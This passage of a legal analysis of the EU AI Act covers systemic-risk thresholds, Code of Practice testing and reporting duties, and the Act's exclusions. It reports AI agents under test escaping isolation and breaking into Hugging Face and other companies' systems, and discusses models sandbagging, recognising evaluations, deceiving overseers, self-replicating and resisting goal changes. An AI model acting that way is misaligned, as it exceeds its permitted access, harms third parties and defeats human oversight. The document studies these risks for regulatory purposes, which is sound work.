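Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would keep the class small. However, the model with 400 billion parameters would no longer be presumed to present a systemic risk, even though it would be just as capable as before. Better training methods also allow developers to get the same capabilities from less compute. A higher threshold therefore makes much more sense for regulating only the leading models than for regulating every model that could help cause a catastrophe.

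### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models?

The Act's definition points towards the first aim, but how far depends on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

Under the first interpretation, the whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Hardly any category would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation to some degree.

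On the second, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of making a nerve agent without an AI model, 1.2% with an older model and 5% with a leading one. The risk is systemic because the leading model increases the attacker's chance much more than the older one does.

On the third reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if other models share them. If old and new models gave equally dangerous medical advice, that could be a systemic risk on this reading but not on the second.

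Hacker and colleagues think the second reading prevails, though they would prefer a more open definition. The second reading fits Article 3(2), which defines risk by probability and severity, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risk as increasing with capabilities. The third reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, because a threshold for exceptional training compute makes little sense if ordinary text generation already counts as a high-impact capability.

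However, they object to the result because less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. Their examples include image generators that "undress" people and old bank AI systems that keep failing. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because newer models overtake it, even though it is no safer and people use it in the same way.

In the nerve-agent example, ordinary models might give an attacker the same 5% chance two years later. The danger would be more widespread, but it would no longer be specific to the leading models. The fixed compute threshold limits this problem in practice, because a model's training compute never goes down and the presumption continues to apply. But a provider whose new model exceeds the threshold can argue that other models are now far ahead.

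The objection is already strong for mass harm, as the nudification scandal showed. It is currently weaker for catastrophic risk, because the most dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the leading models, but it will become stronger as cheaper models gain those capabilities.

### The case for a bright line

Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to impose the duties on only some models. A clear threshold can spare small companies, help providers know whether the duties apply to them, and focus enforcement on the most likely sources of risk. But they object that the Act makes this practical choice part of the definition of systemic risk. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which models the duties cover.

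Compute is also one of the few things a provider can know before training. Dangerous capabilities may become apparent only later, and according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. A rule based only on capabilities could therefore start to apply after the danger had arisen. Benchmarks are also easier to manipulate than compute, because a developer can train a model for a particular test or make it underperform, whereas a training run that uses thousands of chips for months is hard to hide.

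The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. The compute threshold is defensible as a first filter, as long as the Commission corrects the cases where it wrongly includes a model or leaves one out. Providers have every reason to point out that their model was wrongly included, but the Commission or the scientific panel has to notice when a dangerous model is left out. Better ways of assessing models would help them do this, and experts convened by the Commission's research service, JRC (2025), have produced six reports on the subject.

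### ESM3 and the "general-purpose" test

Designation cannot correct every omission, because it applies only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) requires such a model to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. A dangerous model could therefore be too specialised to qualify.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible example, a family of protein-design models called ESM3. A researcher supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help people develop medicines, but perhaps also biological weapons. The smallest version is free to download, while the two larger ones are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

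Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their assessment is subjective and based on the model's documentation, without experiments. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill.

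ESM3 may not count as a general-purpose model because it works with proteins instead of human language. In the Commission's guidelines, the usual sign of a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines set the compute threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Models built only to simulate the weather or physical systems normally don't qualify, however much compute their training took.

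Two parts of the Act suggest that it could cover specialised models such as ESM3. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. This is plausible, but an all-purpose assistant could also process biological sequences, so the reference would make sense even if the Act excluded specialised models.

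The smallest version may also fall below the guidelines' compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. Their figure seems to fit the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If it does belong to that version, the one anyone can download meets neither the compute nor the language criterion, although the guidelines allow exceptions for models that are still general.

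Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. The quickest remedy they propose is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model, preferably while revising its guidelines to recognise generality within a single field such as protein biology. The provider could challenge the designation in court and reasonably argue that designing many kinds of protein is still one kind of task. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose would take longer, but would remove that argument.

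## What must providers of these models do about catastrophic risks?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed. Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify its decision to the AI Office.

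### The four duties in Article 55

The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay"
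- protect the model and its physical infrastructure, such as data centres, with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider cannot tell from words such as "adequate" how much testing or security is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more specific guidance. CSET, a US research centre, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The chapter contains ten commitments, whose full text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

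Suppose a company that has signed the Code sells an AI assistant and plans to train a much more capable model for it, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the Act's compute threshold, so the company notifies the Commission. Under the Code, it must then take the following steps.

### The framework comes first

The company needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it will manage the systemic risks of its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Because providers often have to notify the Commission before training starts, the framework may have to be ready long before the model is. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

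In the framework, the company sets out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will need as the model becomes more capable. The company also estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, which gives the AI Office some warning. It must also say who is responsible for managing risk. One way to meet this requirement is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

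During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it chose in advance, for example each time it uses another quarter of the planned compute. A worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment. The company must do the full assessment before release even if no test result was worrying.

### The four risks that every provider must assess

The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Four of them must always be on it:

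- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier to obtain or build such weapons, or by making them much more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
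- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding software flaws or automating the attack.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The definitions of weapons risks and cyber offence both refer to "significantly" lowering the barriers for attackers, so the company has to compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. In the earlier nerve-agent example, the leading model would probably lower the barriers significantly, but the older model might not.

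The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers manipulation on a large scale or of powerful people, whereas Article 5's ban on manipulation can protect a single user. The Code's definition would include a campaign that used the model to write a different lie for each of a million voters, but not a chatbot that pleads with one lonely user to stay online.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) separates the four specified risks, which need particular attention, from the five broad types of risk within which a provider must look for systemic risks. These five types match the kinds of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

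For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for cyber offence could be the waterworks attack from earlier sections, carried out by someone with modest programming skills.

### Testing what the model can do

The company now has to find out whether the scenario is realistic. It could build a copy of a waterworks network, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and record how often the model breaks in. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which can also include studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions can reveal only the dangers its writers thought of.

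A test can easily make a model look safer than it is, because testers may give up too early or the model may refuse a task it could do. The Code therefore requires testers to put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. Testers must also have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

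The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give a probability, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough, so two companies can both report a "moderate" risk and mean very different things.

### What public benchmarks miss

A company might want to use benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, as evidence for its assessment. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the Code to see whether the questions measure what the Code is concerned with.

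An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the questions. To check its work, the researchers had experts label a sample of 597. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
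| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |

More than 100,000 questions tested models for hallucination. Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control, but even this number overstates how much the questions test for it. Misalignment with human intent accounted for 813 of them, and most of those only tested whether the model knew ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still hide its actions from the people supervising it.

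The study shows that good scores on these six benchmarks provide almost no information about catastrophic risk, but it does not show that nobody tested for it. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, although coding is relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic had used it. They acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo, often confidentially, but object that the public cannot use these tests to hold companies to account.

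Since 2025, developers and government institutes have also begun to test models more with long tasks in simulated environments, where the model acts as an agent with access to tools, and less with exam questions. These tests are closer to what the Code requires, but they don't solve the hardest problem in testing for loss of control, which is that a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of risk.

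### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

With its results, the company has to decide whether the model is safe enough. For each of the four specified risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, the tiers might look like this:

1. The model helps people use software flaws that are already public.
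2. It can carry out a complete attack on a poorly defended network.
3. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended infrastructure.

Suppose the new model reaches the second tier. The company's framework treats this as acceptable if the model refuses most requests for help with attacks and the company monitors for misuse. The company also has to allow a safety margin, since the tests may have underestimated the model and users may get around the safeguards. If the model came close to the third tier, the company might therefore have to treat it as if it had reached that tier.

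Under the Code, signatories may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model and improving its safeguards, and then assess its risks again.

The weakness of this commitment is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability for a mass-casualty attack and names no capability that a model must never have. One company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to such an attack, while another accepts 1 in 1,000, and both could claim to follow the Code. The company profits from releasing a model, while the risk falls on people who may never have heard of it. Competition further discourages strict limits, because a company that adopts them may lose customers to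 one with looser limits.

This freedom has some limits. The company must write down its criteria and explain to the AI Office why they keep the risk acceptable, which makes it harder to loosen them just before a profitable release. Article 55 also remains binding, so the Commission could decide that a company has not mitigated a risk enough even if the company followed its own framework.

Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which let them accept more risk if competitors already have similar models on the market. With such clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for everyone. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office said in July 2026 that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

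Companies can reasonably be allowed to define technical tiers, because they know their models best and the science is still developing. But how much risk of mass death a society should accept for the benefits of a better assistant is a political decision, and engineering expertise does not entitle a company to make it. The Code requires companies to describe whether governments influence the decision, but allows them to answer that governments have no influence.

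### Safeguards and protection against theft

The company in the example needs safeguards before it can release its model. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them.

The safeguards a company can maintain depend on how it releases the model. If people can use it only through the company's servers, the company can filter requests and block an attacker's account. Once anyone can download the model, the filters are easy to remove, and further training may undo its refusals. The Code does not ban open release, but it requires safeguards that suit the form of release, which will probably be much harder to achieve for a downloadable model with dangerous capabilities.

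Safeguards on the company's servers are also useless if someone steals the model. The company must protect it at least against insiders and criminal groups. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies must also defend against "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, which have far greater resources, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that it should not expect an attack from a hostile state.

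The company must guard against insider threats, including from the model itself. It must reduce the risk that the model copies itself out of the company's systems, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

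The company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. They need adequate access, time and resources, and they must not depend on the company financially or in any other way. There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company in the example can't use this exception because its new model is much more capable than its old one. The second applies if the company searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

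The second exception may become important because few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A company that wants to avoid outside scrutiny could also make little effort to find an evaluator. The Code suggests a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, and a company without one must explain why in its report to the AI Office.

That document, the Model Report, sets out the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check what a score means. It must also state the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold.

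The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it has provided an interim version. The company does not need permission to release the model. This could be a serious problem for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall every copy if the AI Office later finds a mistake in the report.

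The public sees much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information. A resident of the city in the waterworks example therefore has no right under the Code to read how the company assessed the danger.

### Watching the model after release

After release, the company must keep collecting information about the model, for example from users' reports, bug bounties or known malware. It must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. If they find a problem, the company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

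According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office has said that providers can analyse how people use a model as part of this monitoring and include the findings in the risk assessment. This helps with dangers that no test predicted. But providers can observe people only while they use the provider's services, so the monitoring is much weaker for models that people run on their own computers.

The company must update its report when it has reason to think the risk may no longer be acceptable, for example after giving the model new tools. For its most capable models, it must normally send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

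The Commission has begun to check this work. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

### When something goes wrong: serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

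- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for providers of high-risk systems.

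| Type of harm | Model provider under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

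These are the latest dates by which the company can report. Under the Code, the time starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the cause, including how the attacker got around any safeguards.

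Providers send Article 73 reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened, rather than mainly to the AI Office. They have two days to report a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. They must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until they have informed the authorities. Where another EU law already has equivalent reporting rules, as for medical devices, providers have to report under Article 73 only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The postponement of Article 6 has made the starting date uncertain, as it has for the right to an explanation.

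In the waterworks example, the city's water fails on Monday and the police find the attacker's conversations with the assistant on Friday. If the police tell the company that day, the company has until Sunday to report. But if the attacker deleted the conversations, the company may never find out that its model was involved. The Code requires it to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, but a news story about a broken water supply is unlikely to mention which AI model the attacker used.

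Whether the incident is "irreversible" is also debatable if engineers restore the water after three days. If it isn't, the company might have five days to report it because of the cybersecurity breach, or ten if someone died. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in its *EU AI Act* that the Code leaves some questions open, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

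Providers may not have to report a failed attack. If staff at a waterworks stop an attacker before he gets in, for example, the case is a "near miss". The provider must consider near misses when it reviews its framework, but does not have to report each one within a deadline. This is a sensible way to limit paperwork for ordinary accidents, but a weakness for catastrophes, because regulators need to learn from failed attempts.

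Companies may hesitate to report for fear of lawsuits. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### Who has signed the Code, and what changes for those who refuse?

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 signatories in August 2025, so some of the early names are no longer on the list.

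xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has accepted the commitments on catastrophic risk but must show in another way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign and was still absent from the list in September 2026. So were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still evaluate its models, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure under Article 55. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, and the European Commission (2025) has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that has not signed must show that it has adequate alternatives. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing these with the Code's measures, and warns that such companies may receive more requests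 for information and for access to their models.

A company that has not signed the Code gains some flexibility. Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a five-day deadline for reporting a stolen model, so Meta could argue that its own experts are good enough and that a report after eight days came "without undue delay". The Commission could reply that the Code shows what adequate protection looks like. This argument would be strong if nearly all of Meta's competitors met the stricter standard, but the Code would still not bind Meta directly.

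Signing the Code gives companies a practical advantage but no immunity. If a signatory follows the Code but does nothing about an obvious danger in its model, the Commission can still rely on Article 55.

### Does the Code neglect fundamental rights?

Critics of the Code argue that it focuses on spectacular dangers and sidelines discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to fundamental rights that AI already causes. Its defenders reply that catastrophic risks should take priority because no other law requires developers to prevent them, whereas the EU already has laws on discrimination and data protection.

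The text partly supports the critics. Companies must always assess four risks, and neither discrimination nor loss of privacy is among them, although the definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics. Companies must define capability tiers for these four risks, but can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

The most important difference comes earlier in the process, because a company has to assess other risks in depth only if it concludes that they are systemic, which requires them to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose that thousands of recruitment products use the new model from the example, and it ranks women over fifty lower than equally qualified men. The company must consider discrimination when it draws up its list of risks. But it could point out that older models discriminate too,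 conclude that the risk is not systemic, and skip the further steps.

However, the Code does cover risks to fundamental rights, which are one of the five types of risk that every signatory must look for. It mentions non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and intimate images made without consent, and lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory must describe in its Model Report how it searched for these risks, so the AI Office can question a company that dismissed discrimination in one sentence.

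The Commission seems to expect providers to consider more than the Code's four specified risks, since its own list of large-scale harms, mentioned earlier, includes threats to fundamental rights. Those threats are not a fifth specified risk under the Code, but a company that ignored them could fall short of what the Commission expects.

The defenders' argument is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control. As earlier sections showed, consumer law barely covers these dangers, and the Digital Services Act covers them only if "public security" is interpreted broadly enough to include them. Criminal law can punish an attacker who makes a weapon, but it does not require the developer to test in advance whether its model would help him.

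The argument does not explain the whole list, though. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks even though several other EU rules already deal with it, including the ban in Article 5 and the Digital Services Act's duties on elections. The protection against discrimination is also weaker than the defenders suggest, because the high-risk rules for recruitment software do not apply until December 2027. Even then, they will apply to the companies that build and use recruitment products, which may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model.

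The Code could answer much of the criticism without changing its priorities by requiring a company to test for discrimination before concluding that the risk is not systemic. The company would also have to give the AI Office the results. These tests would cost far less than a study of biological weapons, and they would show whether the new model's bias is no worse than that of older models.

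## Which large-scale dangers fall outside the AI Act?

The AI Act excludes military AI, AI built only for scientific research, most testing before release and many open-source systems. Its rules on systemic risk may also miss models that a company uses only internally, and harm from many AI agents acting together. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The testing exclusion became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets.

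### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes the sale and use of AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether an army or a private contractor carries out the activity.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law already governs the use of force.

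The AI Act does not require anyone to test an army's early-warning system, keep a human in charge of it or report its failures. Such a system could start a war if it mistook a satellite launch for a nuclear attack.

Whether the AI Act applies depends on the purpose of each use. If an army adapts a civilian navigation system to guide drones, the Act does not apply to the army's use, according to the text of Recital 24 on the website of the data protection consultancy DATUREX. The company that sells the system to civilians keeps its duties for those sales.

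The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore still has its duties under Article 55 if a defence ministry also uses the model. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model trained only for a ministry.

Governments cannot avoid all EU law by invoking national security. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. For example, if a government ordered phone companies to search their customers' data with AI, the EU's Court of Justice could review the order. The article also describes data protection law as a partial safety net. These limits help against surveillance but would not make the early-warning system more reliable.

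*Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026), by the European think tank CFG, calls Article 2(3) of the AI Act a "double blind spot". In the US, contract disputes and court cases are settling how the military may use AI, including a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over targeting. CFG concludes that the AI Act offers no better model. That is fair, although the EU treaties would make it hard for legislators to close the gap even if they wanted to.

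### AI built only for research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

If a university trains a model to find flaws in industrial software, purely to study how such flaws arise, the Act does not require the university to protect the model from theft. A criminal could steal the model and use it against the waterworks in the earlier example.

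The word "solely" keeps this exclusion fairly narrow. A company that studies a model to sell it later also has a commercial purpose, so it has to rely on the separate exclusion for testing. Few universities can afford to train a model as large as the leading commercial ones. But a specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute, so research on a small budget can still carry serious risk.

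### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans in Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50. Legislators wanted to encourage people to share software because sharing supports research and lets others inspect the code.

The AI Act would place almost no duties on a volunteer who published free software that turns a language model into an agent that can run commands on a computer, because a general-purpose agent is not high-risk under the Act. Many people would use the software for harmless office work, but an attacker could use it to search a water utility's network for weaknesses.

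Models have separate rules. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Arab 48 points out that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. A company that lets anyone download such a model for free still has all the duties in Article 55.

The combination of free agent software with a model below the systemic-risk class falls outside the AI Act, and nobody has to assess how dangerous the two are together.

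### Testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

There is a good reason to exempt tests. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, testers may have to switch off its refusals and encourage it to try. A law that applied the rules for products on sale to such tests would discourage them, even though they reveal danger and the Code of Practice requires them.

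The exclusion made more sense when models only produced text. A dangerous answer in a laboratory harms nobody if the testers delete it, but a badly isolated agent can act on real computers. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' live systems (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

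An agent that escapes onto another company's servers fits the AI Act's definition of "testing in real world conditions" badly, since nobody planned to test it there. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if the definition leaves accidents out, a developer that carefully tries a system in a real hospital has to follow the Act while one that loses control of its agent does not, which legislators can hardly have wanted.

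### Models that stay inside the company

Providers have duties only for models they place on the EU market. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, the use is not essential for a product or service offered to others, and it does not affect people's rights.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. An unreleased model that checks every answer a developer's chatbot gives to European customers is arguably essential to that service, so the Act may apply. The Act probably does not apply if the developer uses the model only to write research code at its headquarters in California.

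The research model may be the more worrying of the two. A model that helps to build its successor could hide flaws in the code or copy itself to another computer, even if no customer had used it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, recalls that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised similar dangers in her State of the Union address. She spoke of agents inserting malicious code and of systems that might one day improve themselves. Jahangir adds that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe.

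Recital 97 then seems to remove the exemption for the most dangerous models. It provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties because of their potentially serious effects. But it also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release, so it can be cited both for and against exempting models with systemic risk.

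### When do the duties begin?

The best argument that the duties begin before release is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large initial training run and expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about a model before training starts, which would be strange if the Act had no effect before release.

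The opposing argument has equally firm support in the text. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before release from the Act, with no exception for models with systemic risk. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a recital cannot override an article.

One way to reconcile Article 55 with Article 2(8) is to read them as requiring a company that releases a model in the EU to have also managed the risks that arose while it was developing the model. This reading gives the word "development" in Article 55 a meaning without depriving Article 2(8) of effect.

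However, this solution works badly for accidents. The duty would become enforceable only once the model is released, and a serious accident may lead a company never to release it. A developer whose prototype shut down a city's water supply could avoid the duty by abandoning the prototype.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents escaped the isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The Commission is investigating both this attack and Anthropic's incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

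#### Was the model covered, and was it on the EU market?

These two questions are hard to separate, because the exclusion for testing ends once a model is on the market.

A flagship OpenAI model almost certainly belongs to the systemic-risk class. If OpenAI already offered Sol in the EU in July, its tests took place after release, so Article 2(8) does not exclude them from the Act. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a newer version, but that would probably fail because, under the guidelines, further development by the same provider is normally part of the same model's lifecycle.

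OpenAI would have a much better defence for a model it had not yet released anywhere. Hardwareluxx reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to the test incidents for this reason. A Commission official disagrees, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

The official's argument makes more sense as policy than as a reading of the text. A company hit by an escaped agent suffers the same damage whether or not the agent's model is on sale, but the test in Article 2(8) is whether the model has been on the market, not whether it has affected the market. Effects on the market are part of the definition of systemic risk, which matters only once the Act applies.

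The Commission may not need to win this argument over Hugging Face. If one of the two models was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI's duties for that model are enough to support an investigation. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models would be a harder case.

#### Was it a serious incident?

The attack could have been reportable on several grounds. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so the dates in the table are counted from that day.

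| Possible ground | Argument for | Argument against | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Many companies depend on models that Hugging Face hosts | Access to part of a platform is hardly an irreversible disruption | 22 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Agents broke into another company's live systems | Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches as such | 25 July |
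| Breach of fundamental-rights law | The agents may have reached personal data | This depends on which data they reached and whose | 4 August |
| Serious harm to property | Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems | It is unclear whether repair costs or lost data count as harm to property | 4 August |

The cybersecurity ground for reporting fits the facts best, but it comes from the voluntary Code. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the Act itself requires a report only if the breach led to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The harm to Hugging Face's users seems to have been limited, since Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customers' models, data sets or packages.

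*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. This seems right. An agent might break into a power company's network, look around and leave without damaging anything. Regulators would badly want to know about it, but it would be difficult to identify any of the listed harms.

#### Who had to report, and did they?

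As the model provider, OpenAI had to report, mainly to the AI Office. Hugging Face, the victim, had no such duty under Article 55 because it did not provide the models.

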